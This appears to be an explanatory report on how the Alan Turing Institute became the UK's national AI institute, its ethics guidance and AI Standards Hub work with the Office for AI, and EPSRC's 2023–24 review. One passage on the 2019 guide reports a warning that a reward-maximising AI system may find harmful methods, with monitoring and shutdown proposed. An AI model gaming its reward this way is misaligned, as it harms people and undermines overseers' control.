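# The Alan Turing Institute as the UK's National AI Institute and Its Work with the Office for Artificial Intelligence

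## The Office for AI, the Turing and the title of national institute

The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is a British research charity that works on data science and artificial intelligence. Five universities and a public research funder set it up in 2015, and the UK government calls it the national institute for its field. The Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI) was a civil service unit responsible for carrying out the government's AI policy. In the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, an agreement with industry, the government backed the Turing as a national institute and announced the new Office for AI. The two later worked together on ethics guidance for the public sector and on the AI Standards Hub. The Office for AI no longer exists. The Turing is still the national institute, but ministers gave it the title without writing down what a national institute was supposed to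 do.

### Founding and legal form

The Turing began with a letter to the prime minister. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Workshop series kick-starts operations of new UK Data Science Institute* (2015), Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, titled it "Age of Algorithms" and argued that the country needed a national institute because of its growing need for expertise in algorithms and analytics. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), a five-yearly assessment for the Turing's main public funder, instead credits the Council for Science and Technology, the expert panel that Walport co-chaired.

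Chancellor George Osborne announced the institute in his March 2014 Budget. It was to specialise in data science, and the announcement did not mention AI. The government promised £42 million over five years in its *Plans for world class research centre in the UK* (2014). International peer reviewers then chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London as partners. Each contributed a further £5 million, according to the Wikipedia article *Alan Turing Institute*. The sixth founding member was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), now part of the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

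The Turing is legally a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. It has a board of trustees and is governed by articles of association and a joint venture agreement among its founders. It is therefore outside the state. Ministers influence it mostly through funding from EPSRC, a founding member that provides the core grant that keeps it running. The joint venture agreement also gave the founding universities powers over the institute, including vetoes that EPSRC's reviewers later came to see as an obstacle.

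### "Truly national"

EPSRC's review describes the Turing, at its start in 2015, as the national institute for data science. In 2017 the subject in that title changed, and so did the idea of who should belong to the institute. That March the government commissioned an independent review of the British AI industry from Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentTech, and the two reported in October (UK government, 2017).

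Hall and Pesenti made 18 recommendations, listed in the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017), and four involved the Turing. The most important was that it should become the national institute for artificial intelligence and data science, "truly national and no longer limited to five universities", with AI at the centre of its mission. They also wanted an international fellowship programme, in partnership with the Turing, to bring AI researchers to Britain. The Turing would help coordinate researchers' demand for computing capacity, and would work with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, on a framework for explaining decisions that AI systems make or assist. The recommendation for a national institute bases that status on who belongs to the institute and what it studies, and does not cover what it should do for ministers or for universities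 that stay outside.

Accounts differ slightly on whether the government then extended the Turing's remit to AI or the Turing, a charity, decided this itself. EPSRC's review attributes the extension to "a government recommendation". According to the Turing's own description, which appears in MACC Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*, the institute "clarified" that its remit covered AI after a "stakeholder recommendation". Both terms are defensible, since Hall and Pesenti were independent reviewers working at ministers' request.

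In November 2017 the Turing began announcing new university partners, starting with Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle and Queen Mary University of London. Its chief executive, Alan Wilson, said the step came "in recognition of our role as a national institute", in a statement published by Oxford Mathematics. Birmingham and Exeter followed, and then Bristol and Southampton, which brought the total to 13, by the University of Bristol's count. All eight joined in 2018. New partners had to fit the Turing's research interests and be willing to contribute financially, among other things, according to Queen Mary University of London's *QMUL to join the Alan Turing Institute*. Most British universities were still not partners after this enlargement. In 2023 the Turing started a network open to every UK university with an interest in the field, which began with 36 members, according to Medilink Midlands'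 *University of Birmingham joins new Turing University Network*.

### The wording of the Sector Deal

The government published the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018, when all eight new partners had already been announced. Sector deals were partnerships between Theresa May's government and an industry, intended to raise that industry's productivity. The AI deal was worth up to £950 million, with money from government, companies and universities. Hall and Pesenti signed the foreword with two secretaries of state.

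The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* describes the Turing's status in three inconsistent ways. The executive summary calls it "the national institute for data science and AI". In the list of commitments, ministers promise to support its plans to expand "to become the national academic institute" for the same subjects, a narrower title. Towards the end, they look forward to fellowships at universities in all four UK nations, whose holders would also have a base at the Turing. They expect these fellowships to "transform it into a truly national institute", which implies that it was not yet fully national.

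The drafters probably attached no weight to the differences, but "academic" could have mattered. A national academic institute sounds like a body that serves universities, which is a smaller job than advising government or helping companies. Margot James, the digital minister, used the same phrase on the day of publication, in *Margot James' statement on AI Sector Deal*. A year later, the web version of the UK government's progress report, *AI Sector Deal* (2019), described the Turing as the UK's national institute for data science and AI, without the word "academic".

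The word "truly" stayed in use for longer. In a roadmap published on the UK government's website in January 2021, the AI Council, an expert committee that the Deal had created, asked ministers to "cement" the Turing as a truly national institute, with regional investments and assured long-term funding. Eight years after the Turing received the title, its funder's page, UKRI's *The Alan Turing Institute* (2023), introduced it as the national institute and a few paragraphs later described its ambition to be a truly national one.

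### What came with the title

The Deal lists £42 million of EPSRC funding for the Turing but gives no period for it. Osborne had promised the same sum in 2014 for the institute's first five years, a figure that also appears in the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge announced as one of five key partners*. Up to £342 million of the Deal's £950 million package came from existing budgets, which matches the £42 million plus the £300 million that EPSRC had allocated to research in data science and AI. The £42 million was therefore almost certainly the founding grant, counted again, and the new title brought no new core money. In June 2021, after the first five years had ended, EPSRC awarded the Turing £10 million for a single year, according to the Wikipedia article. The AI Council had asked for longer-term funding five months earlier.

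The fellowships did bring new money. The government planned a first group of ten AI fellows. In 2019 it named five: Neil Lawrence, Tim Dodwell, Yarin Gal, Maria Liakata and Anna Scaife, who were to join the Turing while holding posts at five different universities, according to Research Professional News' *Government announces funding package for research in artificial intelligence and bioscience*. By May 2021 the scheme had £46 million in funding, according to the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021). Ministers promised more fellowships in January 2025, as Times Higher Education's *‘Rhodes Scholarships for AI’ backed under UK action plan* (2025) reported, and on 16 November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new fellows with more than £39 million in funding. Seventeen of the fellows hold interdisciplinary awards, including a professor at the London School of Economics who will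 use AI to study more than a million handwritten wills. The other three hold "global" fellowships.

Control of the scheme has shifted. Hall and Pesenti had imagined a joint venture with the Turing, and in 2019 the government still spoke of helping the Turing deliver the first cohort. EPSRC delivers the 2026 awards, so their name no longer indicates much about the institute.

The Deal also included two smaller commitments. The government undertook to "refer to" the Turing's forthcoming reviews of how different sectors could apply AI in its own strategic thinking. The Turing and the ICO were to write guidance on explaining AI decisions, as Hall and Pesenti had proposed. They jointly published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020, with practical advice for organisations that have to account for such decisions to the people affected. This was the most definite task the Deal gave the Turing,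 and the easiest to check. The Deal has no equivalent of the proposal on computing capacity and refers instead to an advisory board that UKRI had recently set up for high-performance computing.

### What did not come with it

The title has no basis in statute. No Act of Parliament created the Turing or describes its work, and the Sector Deal is a policy paper, which a later government can drop. The Deal does not list the functions of a national institute, require the Turing to advise ministers or require ministers to ask for advice. The closest it comes is the line about sector reviews, which commits the government only to consult work that the Turing was already going to do. The Turing did not get an exclusive role either. EPSRC had 159 other AI grants running at the time, worth £83 million, and in February 2024 the government put £80 million into nine new AI research hubs around the country.

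The same document specifies the roles of three new bodies that the government was creating for itself. The AI Council was to drive action, oversee the Deal's implementation, galvanise industry and advise ministers. The Office for AI was to implement the Deal and the government's wider AI strategy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was to ensure safe and ethical innovation. All three have entries in the table of milestones, under the second quarter of 2018, but the Turing has no entry in the table.

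Part of this is excusable, because ministers can give orders to their own units but can steer an independent charity only by agreement or through grant conditions. That explains the lack of duties but not the lack of a description, since a description would not have reduced the Turing's independence. The nearest thing to one is on UKRI's 2023 page, which gives the Turing the role of convening the field in partnership with EPSRC and adds that it "can provide independent, impartial, and trusted advice" to government, industry and civil society. Whether anyone had to ask for this advice, or listen to it, remained an open question until EPSRC's reviewers took it up that same year.

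### The Office for AI and the other AI bodies

The Office for AI belonged jointly to the business and digital departments, according to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019). IAB UK's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* groups the Office's work under society (ethics, governance and the future of work), adoption across the economy, and foundations such as skills, data and investment. One of the Office's early jobs was to agree an implementation plan, with measures of success, for each part of the Deal. That would have been the natural time to define success for a national institute. The 2019 progress report mentions the Turing's agreements with one French and three Japanese institutes, and the coming fellowships, but no measure of the institute's success.

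The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over the Office for AI when Rishi Sunak created the department in 2023, according to the Wikipedia article *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. On 6 February 2024, Michelle Donelan (2024), the secretary of state, told Parliament that DSIT would drop the separate "Office for AI" branding because AI had become central to the work of the whole department. The office's staff and functions moved into an AI Policy Directorate and remain there, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page.

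It is easy to take the Turing for one of the government's own AI bodies, several of which date from the same few years.

- The Office for AI made and delivered policy, from inside the civil service.
- The AI Council advised ministers through about 20 members from business, universities and public bodies, one of whom was Adrian Smith, then head of the Turing.
- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gave advice on the ethics of data and AI from within government, which disbanded the centre's independent advisory board, as Computer Weekly reported, and in February 2024 renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.
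- The AI Security Institute, which until February 2025 was the AI Safety Institute, is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and flaws.

The government has since withdrawn the Sector Deal. The official page for the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) now directs readers to the Modern Industrial Strategy of June 2025, and every page of the 2019 progress report is stamped 23 June 2025. The Turing kept its title because the title had never legally depended on the document. In July 2026 the prime minister abolished DSIT and split its work among other departments, moving AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Science and research went to an enlarged business department. The Institute for Government called most of this a return to the arrangements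 before 2023. For the Turing, it means that the ministers responsible for AI policy and research funding are once again in different departments.

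## The 2019 ethics guide and the AI Standards Hub

The Turing's first substantial work with the Office for AI was David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a long guide for civil servants in charge of AI projects, published in June 2019. Leslie was the ethics fellow in the Turing's public policy programme. The institute had set up the programme in May 2018, a month after the AI Sector Deal, to help governments use data science and AI.

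The Turing says in its catalogue record for *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* that the programme "partnered with" the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service (GDS), the civil service's digital unit. According to Leslie, the Turing's programme alone supported the work, with public money; the Office for AI did not pay for the guide. Officials contributed time and advice, and Leslie thanks staff at both units by name. He also credits data scientists at the Ministry of Justice, whose collaboration with the Turing began in 2018, according to the ministry's *Principles to practice* (2025).

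The Office for AI and GDS published their own guide to using AI in the same week. They led the project and the Turing contributed the material on ethics, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019). The print version, the UK Government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, has four chapters on choosing, planning and managing an AI project. The fifth summarises Leslie's ethics guide, and officials told readers to consult his full text before acting on the summary.

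### Harms and values

Leslie starts with six kinds of harm. Skewed data or careless design can lead to discrimination. People may be unable to hold anyone responsible for a decision about them, or to learn how the system reached it. AI projects can invade privacy through the data developers collect and by profiling people without their consent. Heavy automation can reduce human contact, while highly personalised services can limit people's exposure to other views. Badly built systems can also give poor results, which hurts people and wastes public money.

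Most of these harms arise when a government department sorts or scores people. Leslie wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases to classify new ones. Government began using chatbots and other generative systems later.

His answer has three layers, from general to specific. The most general is a set of four values, which he calls the SUM values because they "support, underwrite, and motivate" responsible work:

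- respect the dignity of individual people
- connect with each other sincerely, openly and inclusively
- care for the wellbeing of everyone
- protect social values, justice and the public interest.

The values come from bioethics, which focuses on the interests of individuals, and from human rights, which adds legal entitlements. A team first uses the values to decide whether a project is ethically permissible. Leslie does not rank them, but tells the team to discuss how to weigh them when they conflict.

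### The principles, and what "safety" means

The middle layer is the FAST Track principles of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Leslie's minimum standard for fairness, which he calls discriminatory non-harm, is that a system that processes social or demographic data must not harm people through bias. This covers the data, the model's design and effects, and how staff use it. Accountability means that a named person answers for every step and that the records are good enough for others to check. Transparency means being able to explain a result in everyday language and to justify both the result and the process behind it.

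Sustainability here covers a system's long-term effects on people and society, and its technical safety. It has little to do with the environment. Leslie divides technical safety into four objectives. *Accuracy* is the share of cases the model gets right. *Reliability* means that the system behaves as its designers intended. *Security* means that it withstands attack, protects confidential information and stays available to authorised users. *Robustness* means that it keeps working under harsh conditions, such as tampered data or operator error.

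In this guide, "safety" means that a system in use does its job dependably. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, although one passage in the guide comes close to its concerns. Leslie warns that a system which learns by trial and error to maximise a reward may find a method that harms people, and he recommends simulation, monitoring and a means of shutting it down. The word "safety" was already used inconsistently in 2019. The official guide's chapter on project management explains "governance in safety" as making sure that a model shows no sign of bias, which Leslie puts under fairness.

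### Who does what, and when

Values and principles of this kind were already common in 2019, so the third layer, the process-based governance framework, is more distinctive. It is a plan of the whole project that shows who on the team is responsible for each governance task, at which stage they do it, when they must revisit it and how they log it. The team keeps the results in a digital process log, which it can later use to show an auditor, or a person affected by a decision, what happened.

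Several documents feed into the log. A Dataset Factsheet records where the data came from and what the team thought of its quality. A Stakeholder Impact Assessment sets out whom the system could help or harm. The team completes this assessment when it defines the problem, then revisits it before launch and once the system is running. A Fairness Position Statement explains in plain language which definition of fairness the team has chosen. The team also completes safety self-assessments throughout the project. Leslie asks teams to publish the fairness statement, and to publish the impact assessment before launch.

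He also advises teams to keep this work proportionate. A spam filter needs much less of it than a system that affects people's lives, and the team itself judges how much is enough.

### An invented example: screening for benefit fraud

In an invented example, a benefits agency tests a model that picks out claims for investigation. It uses two groups of 1,000 claimants, each with 50 fraudulent claims and 950 honest ones. The model catches 40 of the 50 frauds in each group, but it wrongly flags 2% of the honest claimants in group A (19 people) and 6% in group B (57 people).

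The model is right in 1,904 of the 2,000 cases, an accuracy of 95.2%, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 95%. For rare events, Leslie recommends measuring precision (the share of flagged cases that are frauds) and recall (the share of frauds that the model catches).

His guide lists four definitions of fairness between groups, and the model meets one of them.

| What should be equal | Group A | Group B |
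|---|---|---|
| Share of all claimants flagged | 5.9% (59 people) | 9.7% (97 people) |
| Share of frauds caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest claimants wrongly flagged | 2% | 6% |
| Share of flagged claimants who committed fraud | 68% | 41% |

The agency could demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone in group B. Suppose this cuts the number of people wrongly flagged from 57 to 19, but the model then catches only 30 of that group's frauds. Honest claimants in both groups would face the same risk of being wrongly flagged, and fraudsters in group B would have a better chance of avoiding detection.

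A better model could meet all four definitions at once, but only because the two groups have the same rate of fraud. If group B had 100 frauds, and a model caught 80% of frauds and wrongly flagged 2% of honest people in both groups, 82% of the people it flagged in group B would be frauds, compared with 68% in group A. Leslie warns that such trade-offs are unavoidable. He also lists two definitions that apply to individuals. One requires similar treatment for people with similar relevant characteristics, and the other requires that a person's result would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group.

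He leaves the choice among these to the team and sets no maximum gap between groups. Under his minimum standard, a gap of 57 against 19 would seem to need a remedy or a very good reason. Still, a team that preferred to equalise the share of frauds caught could argue that it had followed the guide, as long as it published its reasoning.

Fairness also applies to the data. If investigators used to scrutinise group B more closely, the records will overstate fraud in that group and the model will reproduce the bias. The team has to look for this and describe the data in the factsheet. It also has to check whether a seemingly neutral input, such as a postcode, is a proxy for group membership.

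Decisions under the other principles are easier to make but also easy to neglect. For accountability, the agency names the people responsible for the data, the flagging threshold and the final decision on each claim, and it logs their work. For sustainability, it records in the impact assessment, at the outset, how a false flag would affect a claimant who depends on the money. It also sets a date to revisit the assessment after launch, since a change in benefit rules could make a model trained on old claims less accurate.

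Transparency requires a caseworker to be able to tell a claimant why the model flagged the claim. That favours a simple model, such as a decision tree, over one whose workings nobody can follow. Leslie allows opaque models if the team has weighed the risks and added tools that explain individual results, but he cautions that the tools of the time could be unreliable. He also drafted a disclaimer to accompany each result, reminding staff that the result rests on population-level data and must not replace their judgement. The guide's closest example to the fraud model is a system that scores the risk to children in social care. Leslie argues that a social worker has to interpret a high score in light of the family's circumstances, which is far more demanding than explaining a result from a cancer scan.

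The scheme's main weakness is that the team largely assesses itself. Leslie provides for public consultation and review by peers and overseers, but gives no outside body the power to stop a project. Only part of the scheme has legal force. As he points out, fairness, accountability and transparency are also principles of data protection law, so an agency that processes claimants' personal data must follow them.

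Officials weakened the scheme in their summary. They kept the values, the principles and the governance framework, but left out the Fairness Position Statement and the Stakeholder Impact Assessment, the two documents that Leslie wanted teams to publish. On outcomes, they told teams to prevent "any discriminatory impact" without mentioning that there are several competing ways to define it.

### What became of the guide

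The Turing was already working with the ICO on the guidance promised in the Sector Deal. The project held two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, which Leslie drew on for his own guide. He was then a principal co-author of the finished guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), according to BMJ Research Forum's *David Leslie*. The guidance addresses the problem of the caseworker and the flagged claimant.

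In 2021 the government's ten-year National AI Strategy made updating the 2019 guide a "key action", according to *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024). This time the Office for AI helped fund the work, together with EPSRC, from 2021 to 2023. According to *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), the Turing produced eight workbooks for public bodies, with training and support, and announced a digital platform to go with them. The SUM values remained, but a summary by The Alan Turing Institute (2024) lists six principles instead of the original four: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. Safety, previously part of sustainability, became a separate principle.

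Departments also asked for tailored versions. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024) adapts the framework for the Department for Business and Trade. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice launched its own ethics framework, which builds on the 2019 guidance. Ministry staff and Turing researchers developed the new framework in a series of workshops.

This is decent evidence of use, though the Ministry of Justice had helped to shape the original and was always a likely user. None of it shows how many teams completed an impact assessment, whether any agency dropped or changed a system as a result, or whether the people affected got fairer decisions.

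The Turing has tended to lose credit for its work. The government's *Data Ethics Framework* (2021) refers readers to the 2019 guide for more on fairness, but credits it to GDS and the Office for AI. The UK Government's *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape*, an official list of such documents, does name the Turing as a joint creator of the wider guide to using AI. Civil servants probably give more weight to advice from the government, so the loss of credit may have helped the guide, but it did nothing to establish what the national institute was for.

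Officials looking for advice today will probably find the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) first. It developed from a 2024 framework for generative AI and sets out ten principles, including lawful and ethical use, security and meaningful human control. The Turing was one of five academic contributors, alongside four technology companies and dozens of public bodies. The Playbook refers readers to *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it attributes to the ICO. The 2019 guide is missing from the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector*, the collection built around the Playbook.

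The Playbook requires central departments, and some of the public bodies attached to them, to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. This requirement is firmer than anything in the 2019 guide, in which Leslie could only recommend publication.

GDS has also brought much of the ethics guidance in-house. In December 2025 it launched a new Data and AI Ethics Framework, announced in its *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). The framework includes a self-assessment tool in which teams record their decisions over the life of a project. Leslie proposed a similar running record, though GDS may not have taken the idea from him. According to Khub's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, more than 100 users across government gave feedback on the framework, and its principles now include safety, privacy and environmental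 sustainability. GDS planned an interactive version for April 2026, according to its *Guidance for AI adoption*.

### The AI Standards Hub

The National AI Strategy gave the Turing a second job, working on technical standards. These are agreed documents, usually voluntary, that set out how to make, measure or manage something. They matter more where there is little law, and in a 2023 white paper the government set out five principles for existing regulators to apply to AI instead of proposing a new AI law. A standard can specify which error rates the agency in the example should measure, on what data, and how to report them, which a principle such as fairness does not. A buyer can write the standard into a contract, and a regulator can accept compliance with it as evidence of good practice.

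International committees of experts write many of these standards, and the countries and companies that take part have the most say over the contents. Large firms can afford to send people, but small firms, charities and academics often cannot, and may not know that a relevant standard is under discussion.

The government announced the pilot of an AI Standards Hub in January 2022, led by the Turing with support from the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), according to Bdaily's *Government backed AI hubs launched* (2022). BSI is the national standards body and organises British participation in writing standards. NPL is the national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. The Turing brought research on AI and its governance. Adrian Smith, then its chief executive, welcomed its selection as the Hub's "home", Computer Weekly reported.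 The Hub launched on 12 October 2022.

The AI Standards Hub has four kinds of activity. Its observatory tracks standards and related policy, and includes a searchable database of standards that are in force or in preparation. The Hub also brings together people with an interest in standards and trains those new to the subject. According to the Hub, its research surveys the field, identifies gaps in existing standards and makes policy recommendations. The Hub's website also lists guidance, including Leslie's 2019 guide.

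The Hub therefore mostly brings people together. BSI and its counterparts abroad still write the standards, and the Hub tries to help more people influence them. This role suits a national institute better than a single university, because the Hub depends on partners that no university controls. EPSRC's reviewers later praised both the Hub and the ethics guidance.

The government body supporting the Hub has changed more than once. NPL's *AI Standards Hub* lists both DSIT and the Office for AI as supporters. DSIT remained a supporter after the Office for AI ceased to exist, and the Hub's website still listed it in May 2026. DSIT was abolished two months later, and it has since been unclear whether the Cabinet Office or the business department is responsible for the Hub, or how much funding the support includes.

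The Hub was still active in 2026, with a global summit scheduled in Glasgow for 16 and 17 March, according to NPL. By then NPL was setting up a government-backed Centre for AI Measurement to develop ways of testing AI systems and get them to market faster. Its tasks include bringing together government, the AI Security Institute, regulators, companies and foreign partners, according to Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement* (2026). This overlaps with the Hub's work, but NPL leads the new centre.

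## The 2023–24 review and what a national institute should do

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, critics asked why the national institute for AI had played so little part in developing large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The Turing's work on ethics and standards did not address this criticism.

In the spring of 2023 Martin Goodson, who ran the company Evolution AI and was active in the Royal Statistical Society, published a post titled "The Alan Turing Institute has failed to develop modern AI in the UK". He called the Turing "at best irrelevant" to that development, a phrase Alex Chalmers quotes in an essay that Muffett (2025) reposted as *How not to build an AI Institute*. Goodson also criticised ministers, and the Royal Statistical Society Data Science and AI Section's *June Newsletter* summarised his post as a complaint about how little the government supported open-source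 AI, meaning models and code that anyone can download and adapt.

The former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague followed on 13 June with *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), writing that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They wanted the government to wind down the Turing's AI function and spend the money on a new national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, which would test advanced AI and find ways to control it. The Turing would have kept its work on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects such as jet engines. Times Higher Education left out the word "AI" when it reported that the Turing's "functions should be wound down", making the proposal sound like closure.

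As evidence, Blair and Hague said that EleutherAI, an open-source research group, and Mila, an institute in Montreal, had achieved a lot on low budgets. They cited an analysis that placed Mila 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers, and admitted that such rankings have serious limits, but they gave no figure for the Turing. Mila's head, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the few researchers who had kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion, an advantage that the Turing could not have acquired in 2017. For the general claim that the Turing had fallen behind, Blair and Hague cited Goodson's post, so their criticism is not fully independent of Goodson's.

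Their other evidence, that the Turing's latest strategy made "little to no mention" of language models, is stronger. Chalmers counts one reference in 66 pages. But he overstates the case in saying that the Turing's output did not mention them until early 2023. In a memo written shortly before January 2023, the AI Council noted that the Turing had been talking to public bodies and companies through a programme on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The work was still at the planning stage, and the council concluded that Britain needed far more computing capacity and research to build such models.

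Adrian Smith, the Turing's chief executive, dismissed Blair and Hague's comments as "ill-informed". He told Times Higher Education that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI, that the Turing was "uniquely placed" to be one, and that ministers should invest more in research. According to the essay on Muffett's blog, Smith also pointed to the briefings and training the Turing had given officials, while Michael Wooldridge, the Turing's director of foundational AI, said "Hindsight is a wonderful thing". Chalmers replies that British newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 model in 2019. In September 2023 the Alan Turing Institute (2023) told a parliamentary inquiry that it planned to use language models in its research on health, the environment and defence.

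Smith and Wooldridge defended the Turing by arguing that its job was to apply AI and advise people about it. They did not claim that it had helped to build the new models. Their defence might have been a good one if someone had written down what the institute's job was, but no one had.

### Turing 2.0

The Alan Turing Institute published the disputed strategy, *Turing 2.0*, in March 2023. Its goals were to do research and apply it to national and global problems, to train people, and to inform public debate. Most of the research would serve three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and healthcare. In 2025 ministers pressed the institute to put defence and security ahead of the other two.

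In the strategy, the Turing argued that a country needs a national institute because universities hold "pockets" of excellence that are rarely big enough to solve a national problem alone, and a charity with no commercial interest can bring them together. It also claimed to offer impartial advice, national leadership and a "front door" through which foreigners could reach British researchers.

The reviewers liked the direction, but EPSRC reported that the panel could not tell from the strategy what results to expect or which existing programmes would stop. This gap mattered because two of the projects the panel praised do not obviously belong to any of the three challenges. Project Bluebird, a partnership with the air traffic service, developed an AI system to control a section of airspace, and Living with Machines combined technology research with the humanities.

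### The panel and its method

EPSRC commissioned the quinquennial review to help it decide how much core funding to give the Turing, and on what terms. Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. The six other external members included two scientists from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport. None of them worked for a founding university or an AI company.

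Between May and December 2023, the reviewers read the Turing's documents and interviewed about 60 people, more than half of whom worked for the Turing or had another role in it. Meanwhile, two teams of UKRI auditors examined the Turing's governance and its use of grants. The Turing's leaders received draft findings in September 2023, and EPSRC published the review in April 2024.

The panel was not fully independent of the Turing or EPSRC. The defence laboratory was one of the Turing's partners. Kedar Pandya of EPSRC sat with the panel as an adviser, and the panel addressed its advice to him. Jennings seems to have been a member of EPSRC's council, since the minutes of its March meeting record his apologies (EPSRC, 2024). Even so, the panel criticised EPSRC quite sharply.

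The review's terms of reference allowed it to compare the Turing with other institutes, but it published no comparison and so did not test Blair and Hague's main criticism. It found strong evidence of good research and focused on a different problem, which it called additionality. Research is additional if a single university or an ordinary research grant could not easily have produced it.

By that test the Turing's record was mixed. The panel gave the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, the Turing's security policy centre, as a good example because it brings policymakers together with researchers from many disciplines. Another was a health data laboratory, run with Goodson's own Royal Statistical Society, which assembled experts to answer the government's questions about Covid-19. The panel also admired the Turing's team of research software engineers, which it thought no university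 could match. But it concluded that some programmes were not additional, and some outsiders complained that the Turing duplicated university work. The essay on Muffett's blog gives plausible examples from the Turing's commercial work. British Airways could have hired academics directly to forecast demand for its flights, and Samsung could have done the same to improve its game recommendations.

### Convening the whole field

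The panel also described four features that a national institute for AI should have, but said they were not a full definition.

A national institute should bring together the best people and organisations in the field, wherever they work, and support useful activities that it does not lead. Industrial and foreign partners told the panel that the Turing did this well. Several called it a "one-stop shop", because they could reach academics at several universities through one contact there.

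British academics were less happy, and some felt shut out. Would-be partners described complicated paperwork or did not know whom to approach. The panel thought the Turing had chosen collaborators selectively, through local and established relationships. It wanted the Turing to do more to help any suitable university form partnerships that can later continue without the Turing, which it distinguished from giving companies access to academics who already work with the institute.

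The most awkward complaint was that the Turing competed with universities for grants and contracts, because a university has little reason to share its plans with a convener that may bid against it. The panel recommended that the Turing explain its position on bidding for public research money and agree with EPSRC when it could enter UKRI's funding competitions, but did not propose banning it from bidding.

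### Independence and the vetoes

A national institute should also be impartial and free of corporate or other vested interests. The panel thought this required a board with a wider range of members, none of whom could veto a decision.

The Turing's board failed on both counts. Under the 2015 joint venture agreement, the trustees took part in operational decisions and each could block a decision, which made change slow and difficult. The founding universities were over-represented. The panel found this hard to justify because those universities no longer contributed core funding, and their original investment, made alongside the first public grant, gave them no claim on later ones. The panel did not dwell on the board membership of Neil Viner, an EPSRC official, who would also have had a veto if every member did.

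According to the essay on Muffett's blog, in 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million. The founders' surplus was not profit, because grants pay for research, and the newer partners had joined only the year before. Still, an institute whose founders receive more in grants than they pay in, and can veto its reform, will struggle to persuade other universities that it is impartial.

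The panel also warned that money from large partners could conflict with the Turing's national role, and that defence partnerships might conflict with its work on responsible innovation. It left both problems to be resolved through better governance, and did not say which side should take priority in either case.

### Representing the UK abroad

The panel wanted a national institute to represent Britain to researchers and governments around the world, and this was the Turing's greatest strength. Foreign interviewees, including the heads of AI institutes in Norway and Spain, spoke well of its profile, and the panel valued an established name that could attract talent and investment. British interviewees had less confidence in the Turing as their representative. To address this, the panel proposed that more British organisations share the benefits of the Turing's foreign contacts.

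This makes the competition with universities harder to resolve. A body that only convened others could stop bidding for research grants and leave the research to them. But the panel believed that the Turing could represent Britain only if it had a global research reputation, which it would struggle to keep without doing its own research. The panel asked for a clearer balance between the two roles but did not suggest one.

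### A defined role towards government

The last feature was a register of interests and a clear role in relation to government, including whether the institute gives advice or carries out commissioned research. The Turing was already giving advice. The panel found that some departments trusted its experts, while others said it could not always respond as quickly as they needed, even though it had placed staff inside departments. A former government insider quoted in the essay on Muffett's blog waited 18 months for a Covid analysis, which was useless by then. The panel also found no single process at the Turing for checking the quality of advice before it went out under the institute's name.

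Smith had wanted the Turing to be the government's trusted adviser on AI. The panel declined to give the institute that role because it had heard conflicting opinions on whether any one body could advise on every aspect of AI, and it had no power to confer the role anyway. If ministers and funders wanted the Turing to advise government as one of its main jobs, they would have to tell it so and provide significant extra money. Advisers who can answer quickly need a different kind of organisation from academics on part-time secondment.

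By then ministers had other sources of advice. In November 2023 they set up the AI Safety Institute, which took on much of the testing that Blair and Hague had planned for Sentinel.

A department that commissions work wants some control over the subject and timetable, which conflicts with an independent charity's need to be able to refuse. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) pointed out that ministers do not choose the Turing's chief executive or chair and play no part in setting its strategy. The piece presented this as an obstacle to reform, but it also makes the Turing's advice worth having when it is unwelcome. A written agreement on what each side could expect would have helped, and the panel was right to ask for one.

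### Conditions and money

The panel supported another five years of core funding, subject to four conditions.

| Condition | What the Turing had to provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A revised constitution, agreed with EPSRC, to end the founding universities' control | December 2024 |
| Clarity of strategy | The expected results of Turing 2.0, and how the three challenges fitted with existing research | March 2024 |
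| Implementation plan | Milestones, performance indicators, and a list of activities to start, stop or change | March 2024 |
| Financial plan | Expected income and spending for five years, and a response to the financial audit | March 2024 |

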